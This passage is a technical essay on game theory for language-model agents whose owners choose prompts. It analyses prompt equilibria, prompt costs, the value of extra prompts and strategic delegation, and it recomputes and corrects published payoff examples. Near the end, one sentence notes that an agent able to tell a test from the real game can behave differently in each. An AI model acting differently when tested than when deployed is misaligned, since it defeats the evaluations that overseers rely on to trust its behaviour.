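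Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed a broader class of preferences over payoffs and complexity and again found tight restrictions on equilibrium. These restrictions depend on details of the model. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that if using more memory lowers a player's utility and players can mix between automata, any feasible pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

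How the modeller measures complexity matters just as much. Halpern and Pass count tit for tat as needing no memory, because their machines receive the opponent's last move as an input. They consider a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, in which later rounds count for less. The best response to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires the machine to keep count of the rounds. With 20 rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 per round and Halpern and Pass's payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24 points. If the penalty for using memory is larger than that, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium. This explanation does not carry over easily to language-model agents, because their prompts often list all the earlier rounds, so the agents don't need to keep count themselves.

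Aumann's *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* applies utility maximisation to rules of thumb. An act-rational person picks the best act in each situation, while a rule-rational person follows the rule that does best overall in situations of that kind. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $100, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People usually reject offers of $20, although accepting would leave them richer. Aumann attributes this to a rule against letting others push you around, enforced by pride and the desire for revenge.

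A company that uses one prompt for thousands of negotiations is choosing a rule in this sense. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, nine in ten opponents play rock, paper and scissors 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the tenth plays them 30%, 50% and 20%. Always playing rock earns 0.2 against the common type and loses 0.3 against the rare one, for an average of 0.15, the highest any single distribution can achieve. A player who could recognise the rare type would switch to scissors against it and average 0.2.

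Aumann's *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) attributes the rules people follow to evolution rather than to calculating which rule is best. Evolution, on this account, favours rules that work in ordinary situations, though they may fail in contrived ones. *Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) objects that Aumann's approach only calls for evolutionary explanations within behavioural economics and is not a new paradigm. The objection matters less for prompts, since a company can measure each prompt's average payoff and choose deliberately.

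### Limits that nobody chooses

Other theories of bounded rationality treat the limit on reasoning as a property of the player. In level-*k* models, a level-0 player acts naively, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The modeller infers a player's level from its choices.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studies this kind of reasoning in language models. In one of its games, two players each demand a whole number from 1 to 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing, or both get nothing if the demands are equal. If a naive player demands 20, a level-1 player demands 19 and expects 15.2, a level-2 player demands 18 and expects 14.4, and a level-3 player demands 17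 and expects 13.6.

Players can choose a level of reasoning by choosing a prompt that tells the model what to assume about the opponent. Suppose each player has three prompts, which reliably produce the demands of levels 1, 2 and 3 (19, 18 and 17). Both players choosing level 3 is then an equilibrium, even though their demands clash and both get nothing. A player who switched to 18 or 19 would have the higher demand and still get nothing.

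In quantal response models, players make mistakes, but they less often make mistakes that lose them more payoff. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ*u*), where *u* is its expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses every action with equal probability, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock, paper and scissors have expected payoffs of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 5, the player chooses them about 59%, 5% and 36% of the time and earns about 0.14 per game. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds this way to the others' actual, error-prone play.

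The modeller usually estimates λ from observed moves. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models but warns against reading its estimates as a basic measure of the models' rationality. The payoffs used in the estimation include a bonus for bluffing that was not part of the game, and the method ignores learning between rounds.

Quantal response and Zhu's model predict different effects of higher stakes. In quantal response, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so the player makes fewer mistakes. In Zhu's game, doubling the payoffs leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged, and the model behaves as before unless its prompt or information mentions the stakes.

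### When prompts cost something

Stakes affect the choice of prompt if prompts are costly. Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of prompt *x*, including the price of the tokens the model produces in response. A player then maximises *V*(*x*, *y*) − *c*(*x*), the expected payoff minus the cost. Suppose a long prompt raises the expected payoff from 1.0 to 1.2 but costs 0.3 more than a short one. The player chooses the short prompt. If the stakes double and the costs stay the same, the long prompt adds 0.4 to the expected payoff, so the player chooses it instead. The player maximises utility in both cases, but someone who saw only its moves might conclude that it had become more rational.

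As with the token charges in Mammadli and colleagues' model, an equilibrium still exists when the prompt sets are finite, provided that the charge for a mixture of prompts is no more than the average charge for those prompts. Halpern and Pass prove a matching result for programs.

Costs can have surprising effects in such an equilibrium. Return to the matching-pennies example, in which A chooses between A80 and A30, and D between D70 and D20. Without costs, A uses A80 with probability 0.4 and D uses D70 with probability 0.6. Now charge A 0.1 for using A80. A will mix only if both prompts have the same net payoff, so D's probability *t* of using D70 must satisfy

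0.24*t* − 0.36(1 − *t*) − 0.1 = −0.16*t* + 0.24(1 − *t*)

which gives *t* = 0.7. A uses the expensive prompt exactly as often as before, because A's probabilities depend on D's payoffs, which have not changed. The charge instead changes D's behaviour, and D's model now shows heads 55% of the time instead of 50%. A loses 0.04 per game on average, which is exactly what it spends on the prompt.

An equilibrium may not exist if randomising reduces a player's utility more than playing a fixed move does. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a program that always makes the same move reduces its player's utility by 1, and a program that randomises reduces it by 2. If a player randomises, some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent and has a reduction that is smaller by 1, so the player gains by switching to it. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium.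 But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by changing to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. The argument works whenever the three fixed moves reduce utility by the same amount and randomising reduces it by more.

Even a large allowance of free computation, say 10,000 steps, does not restore the equilibrium if the only source of randomness is a fair coin. After any fixed number of tosses *T*, the probability of each move is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which cannot equal one third. But a program can come extremely close, so there is an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

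For prompts, whether an equilibrium exists depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors loses 1 unit of utility for using "Play rock", "Play paper" or "Play scissors" and 2 for using "Choose uniformly", and the model follows all four prompts perfectly. If each player must submit a single prompt, Halpern and Pass's argument applies and there is no equilibrium. If players can instead pick a prompt with a random number generator at no loss of utility, there is an equilibrium in which both use each of the first three prompts a third of the time. Computers need very little computation to generate random numbers, so this kind of non-existence is unlikely to matter much in practice.

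A more serious difficulty is that costs can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass point out that any strategy a program can carry out becomes optimal if the alternatives have high enough costs. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. With language models, tokens have a known price, so a researcher can fix that part of *c*(*x*) before looking at which prompts the players choose. The time a person spends writing and testing a prompt is harder to measure as a cost.

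## How do the outcomes differ from classical Nash equilibrium, and who gains?

When using a prompt carries no penalty, a game over prompts differs from the underlying game only in the action distributions that the players can produce. The outcome can still match a classical Nash equilibrium if the players can produce the distributions in that equilibrium.

### When the outcomes coincide

A classical equilibrium remains an equilibrium of the game over prompts if each player's equilibrium strategy lies in that player's convex hull. The first matching-pennies example met this condition because both players could show heads half the time by mixing their prompts.

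The game over prompts may also have other equilibria, since a pair of distributions can be stable simply because neither player has a prompt that exploits it. Such an equilibrium is also a classical one if no single action would earn either player more against the opponent's distribution than that player already gets. If some action would earn a player more, the equilibrium is not classical, and that player keeps its prompt only because it has no better one.

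In zero-sum games, the payoffs can match those of classical Nash equilibrium even when the behaviour does not. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors averages 0 against any opponent, so if both players can produce it, neither averages less than 0 in equilibrium. Since their payoffs add up to 0, both must average exactly 0 in every equilibrium over prompts, including any in which they do not play uniformly. The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game in which both players can produce their classical equilibrium distributions.

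### An equilibrium that the prompts rule out

Recall the version of matching pennies in which A has a 60% prompt instead of its 30% one, so that A cannot show heads half the time. If A shows heads with probability *p* and D with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which gives this table:

| | D70 | D20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A80 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| A60 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

D20 is better for D in both rows, and A's best reply to it is A60. A therefore loses 0.12 per round in the only equilibrium, whereas both players average 0 in the classical one.

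Only A has lost access to its classical strategy, but D's behaviour changes too. D now shows tails 80% of the time, although it could still show heads half the time, which would protect it against any opponent. An opponent who could always show tails would win 0.6 per round against D, but none of A's prompts makes it always show tails, so D can safely favour tails. D's prompts also limit it, since it would win 0.2 per round if it could always show tails.

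### Zhu's rock-paper-scissors examples

Zhu illustrates the difference from classical equilibrium with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player has two prompts. A's prompt *x*1 tells its model to exploit the opponent's most frequent move, and *x*2 tells it to choose uniformly. D's prompt *y*1 asks for random play, and *y*2 tells the model to exploit patterns by countering the last move. The prompts lead to these probabilities:

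| Prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| *x*2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| *y*1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| *y*2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Zhu gives A's expected payoff as about 0.075 for *x*1 against *y*2 and 0.015 for *x*2 against *y*2, and presents (*x*1, *y*2) as a reasoning equilibrium that lies outside the classical one. The published distributions do not produce these payoffs. Against *y*2, rock earns A 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The expected payoff of *x*1 is therefore

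0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0

The other three pairs each include a uniform prompt, so they also give 0. In this example, A gains nothing by using *x*1 against *y*2 because *x*1 makes it play rock exactly as often as scissors, and its losses with one cancel its wins with the other.

Since all four payoffs are equal, every pair of prompts is an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a player who switched would lose nothing. With the payoffs that Zhu printed, (*x*1, *y*2) would not be an equilibrium, because D would be losing 0.075 per game and could cut its loss to 0 by switching to *y*1. Zhu picks the pair with the highest payoff for A and assumes that neither player can improve, without checking D's alternatives.

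The distribution for *x*1 is also strange. A has seen D play rock, paper and scissors 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Rock is the best answer to an opponent who favours scissors, but *x*1 leads A's model to play paper 60% of the time. Against D's observed play, this "exploit" prompt would lose an average of 0.12 per game (0.2 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.12).

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* extends the example to five prompts for each player. A's new prompts tell the model to counter the last move (*x*3), minimise risk (*x*4) or mimic the opponent (*x*5). D's prompts include responding in proportion to A's past moves (*y*3), choosing the safest option (*y*4) and anticipating bait (*y*5). The table gives A's expected payoffs, recomputed from the published distributions, which appear in brackets in the order rock, paper, scissors:

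| | *y*1 (uniform) | *y*2 (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | *y*3 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | *y*4 (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | *y*5 (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*1 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| *x*2 (uniform) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*3 (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.025 | 0.03 |
| *x*4 (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| *x*5 (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

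The chapter proposes (*x*5, *y*3) as the equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.02 to A. An equilibrium payoff must be 0, because each player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing a uniform prompt. Against *y*3, rock earns A −0.4, paper 0 and scissors 0.4, so *x*5 earns 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0. Even with this correction, the pair is not an equilibrium, because D can gain 0.02 by switching to *y*5. Rock then earns A 0.3, paper −0.2 and scissors −0.1, so *x*5 earns 0.09 − 0.08 − 0.03 = −0.02. The chapter also gives the payoff of *x*3 against *y*5 as 0.04, but it should be 0.03.

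A pair of single prompts is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in its column, so that A will not switch, and the lowest in its row, so that D will not. The only such pairs are *x*2 with *y*1, *y*2, *y*3 or *y*4. The pair (*x*2, *y*5) fails because A could gain 0.03 by switching to *x*3. A also cannot mix prompts in equilibrium. If A ever uses *x*3, D can gain by using *y*3, and if A avoids *x*3 but sometimes uses *x*1, *x*4 or *x*5, D can gain by using *y*5. A therefore uses *x*2, and so plays uniformly, in every equilibrium.

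Zhu's general claim is correct, as matching pennies shows, but the rock-paper-scissors examples do not establish it in the way Zhu intends. In some of their equilibria, a player does depart from uniform play. In (*x*2, *y*3), for example, D plays paper 60% of the time, and A cannot exploit this because A has no prompt that plays scissors more often than rock. But both players still average a payoff of 0, and both could play uniformly. Zhu writes that the players will find it difficult to reach the classical equilibrium without expanding their mindsets, but *x*2 and *y*1 already produce it.

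Removing *x*2 fixes the chapter's example, because no mixture of A's remaining prompts is uniform. In equilibrium, A then uses *x*3 with probability 2/9 and *x*5 with probability 7/9, while D uses *y*3 with probability 5/9 and *y*5 with probability 4/9. A loses about 0.009 per game. An unrestricted opponent could win about 0.18 per game against D by playing scissors, but A cannot play scissors more than 30% of the time.

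Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeat the uncorrected claim in their survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They write that Zhu's framework shows reasoning equilibria diverging from classical outcomes, and they attribute this to the distinctive strategic behaviour of language-model agents. But the divergence has nothing to do with language. Two people who could choose only by flipping biased coins would face the same problem in matching pennies. Hao and colleagues also conclude that models can converge on new equilibrium-like behaviour through repeated dialogue and prompting. Zhu's examples cannot support that conclusion because they are calculations about a single simultaneous move.

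### A restricted choice against a fixed opponent

Zhu's Theorem 2 holds the opponent's behaviour fixed and compares two versions of the same player. One can choose any action distribution, and the other can choose only a prompt. Let *u*\* be the highest expected payoff that the unrestricted player can get, and *ũ*\* the highest that the player with prompts can get. The theorem is that

*u*\* ≥ *ũ*\*

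Every prompt induces some action distribution, and the unrestricted player could choose that distribution directly. The unrestricted player can therefore match the best prompt's payoff and may be able to exceed it.

The gap depends on how often the best prompt leads the model to take inferior actions, and on how much lower their payoffs are. In the first section's invented example, the exploiting prompt led the model to play paper and scissors 20% of the time each, though their payoffs were 0.5 and 0.1 lower than rock's. The prompt's payoff was therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 below the best reply's. Mixing prompts cannot narrow this gap, because an average of payoffs never exceeds the highest one. The gap disappears only if some prompt makes the model choose a best action every time.

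Zhu introduces the theorem by writing that the classical equilibrium "always weakly outperforms" the reasoning equilibrium for the attacker, but this is true only if the defender's behaviour stays the same. In equilibrium, the defender may also behave differently once the attacker's options change.

### Ranking mindsets

Zhu calls a player's mindset open if the player can produce any action distribution, and closed if its prompts and model limit which distributions it can produce. The theorem suggests ranking closed mindsets by expressiveness, where one mindset is more expressive than another if its reachable set contains everything in the other's. The number of prompts does not matter. A thousand prompts that all produce the same distribution are less expressive than two prompts that produce that distribution and a different one.

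Many mindsets cannot be ranked this way, because a more expressive model must be able to reproduce everything a weaker model does, including its mistakes. If a poor model makes a blunder that no prompt can induce in a capable model, the capable model is not more expressive than the poor one.

The ranking works better if it compares the convex hulls of the reachable sets, which include the distributions players can reach by mixing prompts. Suppose one player has prompts that show heads 30% and 80% of the time, while another has a single prompt that shows heads 50% of the time. Neither reachable set contains the other, so Zhu's definition does not rank them, even though the first player can reach 50% by mixing. If one player's hull contains another's, the first player will do at least as well against any fixed opponent, whatever the payoffs. Conversely, if the second player can produce a distribution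 outside the first player's hull, that distribution will do better than anything the first player can produce under some payoffs. For example, if heads pays 1 and tails pays nothing, a player who can show heads 90% of the time earns more than one who can show heads at most 80% of the time.

Zhu likens this ranking to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) compares sources of information about an unknown fact, which it calls experiments. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 70%. Anyone who hears the better forecast can imitate the worse one by randomly reversing it a quarter of the time, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Adding noise in this way is called garbling. Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for a single decision-maker,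 whatever the payoffs, exactly when garbling the first can reproduce the second, as Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) explain in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another equivalent condition, which is that every strategy achievable with the worse source is also achievable with the better one. This condition is the closest match to Zhu's ranking, but Blackwell's decision-maker can take any action and lacks information, while a player with fewer prompts may have the same information and be able to do less with it.

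*Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) connects having more strategies with having more information. More information gives a player more strategies, because the player can make its action depend on what it has learned. Gossner also proved the converse. Whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, one can construct a pair of games with the same strategies and payoffs in which those players have more information instead. Research on the value of information, including cases where information does harm, is therefore a useful guide to the value of extra prompts.

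### Zero-sum games reward extra prompts

Zhu warns that greater expressiveness may not help in a game, because an opponent may exploit it. In a two-player zero-sum game without prompt costs, however, giving a player extra prompts cannot lower its equilibrium payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, note that the payoff a player can guarantee never falls when the player gains a strategy, and never rises when the opponent gains one. The player can ignore a new strategy and keep its old guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the guaranteed payoff is also the equilibrium payoff. For instance, giving A back its 30% prompt in matching pennies raises its payoff from −0.12 to 0. Lehrer and Rosenberg report that information likewise cannot hurt the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, but can in other games.

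Costs can upset this result. In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, Seeman (2013) studied games in which the payoffs before costs always add up to the same total. If only one player's costs vary between strategies, lowering that player's costs cannot hurt it in equilibrium. If both players' costs vary, it can. One of Seeman's examples has these payoffs before costs, with A's first:

| | D1 | D2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
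| A1 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| A2 | 4, 2 | 1, 5 |

Suppose these are prompts, with A1 costing A 1.5 and D2 costing D 3.5. In the only equilibrium, each player uses its two prompts equally often, and A earns 2.5 on average after costs. If A1 becomes free, it is better for A than A2 whatever D does, so A always uses it. D then always uses D2, which earns it 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while D1 would earn it 0. A now earns only 2 per game, half a point less than when A1 had a cost.

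### When both players gain a prompt

Outside zero-sum games, both players can lose when both have more options. Return to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that no available prompt makes either model cooperate less than 40% of the time. If a player's model cooperates with probability *p* and the opponent's with probability *q*, the player's expected payoff is

1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*

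The payoff falls as *p* rises, so each player picks the prompt with the lowest cooperation rate, 40%. Each then earns 1 − 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.16 = 2.04, about twice the 1 point each gets in the classical equilibrium.

Now suppose that a new prompt makes a model defect every time. If only one player has it, that player earns 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and the other earns 0.6. If both have it, both use it and earn 1. The row player's payoff comes first:

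| | Other player lacks the prompt | Other player has the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks the prompt | 2.04, 2.04 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| Has the prompt | 2.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

The choice of whether to acquire the prompt is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better with the prompt, whether or not the other has it, yet both would do better if neither had it. Both would therefore gain if a platform barred the prompt for everyone.

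This example also shows why Theorem 2 does not carry over to equilibria. Against an opponent whose model cooperates 40% of the time, a player earns 2.6 with unrestricted choice and 2.04 with restricted choice, consistent with the theorem. But if both players become unrestricted, each earns less than when both were restricted. Zhu suggests that players may eventually surpass classical equilibrium payoffs by making their mindsets more expressive, but in this example they surpass them because their mindsets are limited.

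### A player hurt by its own new prompt

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player is harmed by its opponent's new prompt, while its own new prompt always helps it. In other games, a player can lose by gaining a new prompt even if its opponent's options stay the same. Suppose seller A has only one prompt, X, which makes its agent deliver goods of the promised quality. Buyer D can place a large order (L) or a small one (R). A large order gives each player 2, and a small one gives A 0 and D 1. So D places the large order, and A earns 2.

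A then gains a second prompt, Y, which makes its agent cut corners:

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Y | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Y earns A one point more than X whichever order D places, so A will use Y. When A uses Y, D gets 0 from a large order and 1 from a small one, so D places the small order. The only equilibrium is now (Y, R), and A's payoff has fallen from 2 to 1. A can't avoid this loss by promising to keep using X, because A would gain by breaking the promise and D therefore has no reason to believe it.

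The loss can be much larger. Leonardos and Melolidakis suggest an example based on the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. In a common version, both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Suppose A's only prompt leads to a claim of 100, while D can make any claim. D claims 99 and gets 101, and A gets 97.

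When A has only one prompt, which leads to a claim of 100, it gets 97 points. If A gains a prompt that leads to a claim of 99, D can no longer count on A claiming 100. A would undercut or match D's claim if it could, so D claims 98 and A gets 96. Each time A gains a prompt for the next lower number, D lowers its claim by one and A loses another point. Once A can claim every number down to 3, D claims 2 and A gets nothing. When A can also claim 2, it has 99 prompts, and both players claim 2 and get 2 points each.

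Gaining an ability can leave a player worse off, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. In one of Seeman's examples, two players, A and D, each decide whether to factor a large number, that is, find the smaller numbers that multiply to give it. A player who factors it gets 1. A player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. If A's computer is too weak to factor the number, D has to do it, and A gets 3. If A has a faster computer, that equilibrium still exists, but there are two more. In one, only A factors the number, and in the other, each player factors it with probability 11/13. A gets 1 in both. A can therefore no longer be sure of getting 3, because D might refuse to factor the number, expecting A to do it.

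A player can benefit in the same way from a language model that cannot follow a certain instruction. If every prompt leads A's model to refuse a task, D cannot gain by waiting for A to give in. Seeman recounts a related finding by Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet that a player limited to simple strategies may gain from the limit because it makes a threat credible. Gilboa and Samet called this "the tyranny of the weak".

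### What the opponent must know

In the buyer-and-seller example, A's new prompt hurts A only because D reacts to it. If A acquires Y secretly, D still expects good quality and places the large order, and A earns 3 instead of 2. D reacts only if it believes that A probably has Y, understands what A's model does with Y, and knows enough about A's payoffs to expect A to use it. D does not need to see which prompt A uses in a particular sale.

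How sure does D have to be? Let *h* be the probability that D assigns to A having Y. Since A uses Y whenever it can, a large order gives D an expected payoff of 2(1 − *h*), while a small order always gives it 1. D therefore places the large order if *h* is below one half and the small one if *h* is above one half. A's payoffs are:

| | D thinks A probably lacks Y | D thinks A probably has Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
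| A lacks Y | 2 | 0 |
| A has Y | 3 | 1 |

Having Y raises A's payoff by one point in either column. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 only when A gains Y and D's belief changes as well. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, made this point about information. He argues that the situations with and without the information should be compared inside one larger game, in which the opponent is uncertain which one holds. He shows that a player who alone receives better information cannot then be worse off in equilibrium. The usual demonstrations that information can hurt instead compare equilibria of two separate games, and the opponent knows which one it is playing.

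Despite Neyman's argument, the danger remains for players who choose prompts. Opponents may know which models are on the market and what those models can do, so a widely advertised capability changes both what A can do and what D expects. A player can reach the bottom-left outcome in the table only if its new prompt stays private. An opponent's mistaken belief can also hurt a player. If D wrongly believes that A has Y, A earns 0, the worst result in the table.

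A therefore wants D to think that A lacks Y, whether or not it does. Seeman uses similar reasoning to explain why people may signal that they are less able than they are. A could not persuade D just by saying that it lacks Y, because a seller with Y would say the same. A would have to let D inspect its agent, or commit to X in a way that D could verify before ordering. Such a commitment would restore A's payoff of 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that extra strategies never lower the payoff of a player who can publicly commit to a strategy before the opponent moves.

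## Does it pay to give an agent instructions that differ from one's own goals?

A player can increase its own payoff by instructing its agent to pursue a different goal, if the opponent sees the instruction, or learns its effects, and responds in a way that helps the player. Economists call this strategic delegation. In their standard example, the players are company owners and the agents are managers.

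### Two companies that reward sales

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied two companies that sell the same product. Each owner wants the highest possible profit but can pay a manager partly for sales revenue. Each manager then sees both pay schemes and decides how much to produce. Suppose company A produces *q*, company D produces *r*, and the price minus the unit cost is 1 − *q* − *r*.

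A's profit is *q*(1 − *q* − *r*), so a manager who maximises profit produces (1 − *r*)/2. If D's manager does the same, both produce 1/3 and each company earns 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.111.

A reward for sales makes a manager disregard part of the production cost, as if each unit earned an extra amount. Let that amount be *s* for A's manager and *t* for D's. A's manager then produces (1 + *s* − *r*)/2 and D's produces (1 + *t* − *q*)/2. Solving the two equations gives

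*q* = (1 + 2*s* − *t*)/3 and *r* = (1 + 2*t* − *s*)/3

Raising *s* makes A's manager produce more and D's manager produce less. A's true profit, which leaves out the imaginary extra amount, is

(1 + 2*s* − *t*)(1 − *s* − *t*)/9

A's profit is highest when *s* = (1 − *t*)/4. If D's manager maximises only profit (*t* = 0), A's owner does best with *s* = 0.25. A then produces 1/2 and earns 0.125, while D cuts its output to 1/4 and earns 0.0625. But D's owner can also reward sales, and each owner's choice is the best response to the other's only when *s* = *t* = 0.2. Each company then produces 2/5 and earns 2/5 × 1/5 = 0.08.

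With agents in place of managers, the owners might choose between the prompts "Maximise profit" and "Maximise profit, but count an extra 0.2 for every unit sold". Their profits, with A's first, are:

| | D: maximise profit | D: count an extra 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: maximise profit | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| A: count an extra 0.2 | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both owners distort their agents' goals and both earn less as a result.

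The best distortion depends on how the opponent responds. When companies with slightly different products compete on price, a company usually raises its price if its rival does. Fershtman and Judd show that owners then discourage sales so that managers charge more. Suppose each company sells 1 minus its own markup plus half its rival's markup. Managers who maximise profit choose markups of 0.667, and each company earns 0.444. If the owners can distort their managers' goals, the markups rise to 0.727 and each company earns 0.463, so both owners gain while customers pay more.

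Direct orders complicate the argument. If A's owner orders an output of exactly 1/3, A's manager cannot react to D's pay scheme, and D's owner does best by producing 1/3 too. Two such orders form an equilibrium with the classical outcome. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners will avoid fixed orders if demand or costs are uncertain, because they want managers to respond to conditions the owners cannot see. A player has the same reason to prefer a prompt that leaves the model some discretion.

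### An instruction that the opponent cannot see

A sales reward helps A only because D's manager cuts production in response. Suppose each manager sees only its own pay scheme. If D's manager expects A to produce 0.4, it produces 0.4 itself, whatever A's owner has told A's manager. A's owner can then secretly change the instruction to "Maximise profit". A produces 0.3 and earns 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0.08. D's owner has the same incentive to switch, which disappears only when both companies produce 1/3, as in the classical equilibrium.

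Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks when a hidden contract can work as a commitment. He argues that it cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between an employer and an employee, and both have the same preferences over income and effort. If these conditions fail, terms that the employer includes for other reasons may also commit the employee. A comparable term in a prompt would be a spending limit that guards against a model's expensive mistakes. An opponent who knows that every sensible user of that model sets such a limit can count on it without reading the prompt.

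In Zhu's simultaneous game, neither D nor D's model sees A's prompt, so changing it doesn't affect D's action distribution. A can still gain from a prompt with a false goal, but only if it improves the play of A's own agent. For instance, if a model produces too little when told to maximise profit, adding an imaginary sales bonus to the prompt might correct the error.

Opponents may also have partial information about each other's instructions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models players who submit programs, each of which receives some information about the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change its program's action without changing what the opponent observes, the outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. Publishing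 a prompt therefore achieves nothing if the player can secretly add a second one. Testing the opponent's agent beforehand has a similar weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from the real game can behave differently in each.

### When agents learn from each other's moves

If agents play repeatedly, an instruction can influence the opponent even though nobody else reads it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) studies users who each report their payoffs to a learning algorithm, which then plays many rounds for them. The algorithms minimise regret, the difference between what an algorithm has earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm doesn't see the other user's report, but it adapts to the other algorithm's moves, which depend on that report. The users are therefore playing a game in which they choose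 reports, much as Zhu's players choose prompts.

In one example, user A has these payoffs:

| | D plays left | D plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays top | 1 | 3 |
| A plays bottom | 2 | 4 |

A always earns 1 more by playing bottom than by playing top. D does best by playing left against bottom and right against top. If both users report truthfully, the algorithms learn to play bottom and left, and A earns 2. If A instead reports a payoff of 5 for top and left, where its true payoff is 1, its algorithm ends up playing top half the time, and D's algorithm plays left only a quarter of the time. By A's true payoffs, top then earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 and bottom earns 3.5, for an average of 3. A's algorithm plays the worse action half the time, but A still comes out ahead because D's algorithm plays right more often.

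Kolumbus and Nisan call a game manipulation-free if truthful reports are an equilibrium. Their results for two players are:

| Type of game | When is it manipulation-free? | What happens when users misreport in equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One player has an action that is always best | Never, if committing publicly to an action first would change the outcome and users can misreport widely enough (Theorem 1) | Both may gain. In the example above, A's payoff can approach 3 and D's 4 |
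| Two companies choose quantities, with linear demand and costs | Only if a company would produce nothing under truthful reports, or neither has production costs (Theorem 3) | If both keep producing, neither gains. A company that drives its rival out earns at least as much as before (Theorem 2) |
| Games like matching pennies, with two actions each | Only if swapping the players leaves the equilibrium probabilities unchanged (Theorem 5) | Both earn the same as with truthful reports (Theorem 4) |

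Their main example with companies is Fershtman and Judd's game with profits a quarter as large. Each company earns 1/36 if both report their costs truthfully. If only one understates its cost, it earns 1/32, but in equilibrium both do so and each earns 1/50.

Ordinary matching pennies is manipulation-free, meaning that neither player gains by misreporting its goals, because each player shows heads half the time. Versions with unequal prizes may not be. In one such version, the players average 1/5 and 1/3 when both report truthfully. The first player can raise its average to 1/3 by reporting a prize of 1 instead of 2. When both choose their reports strategically, they average 1/5 and 1/3 again.

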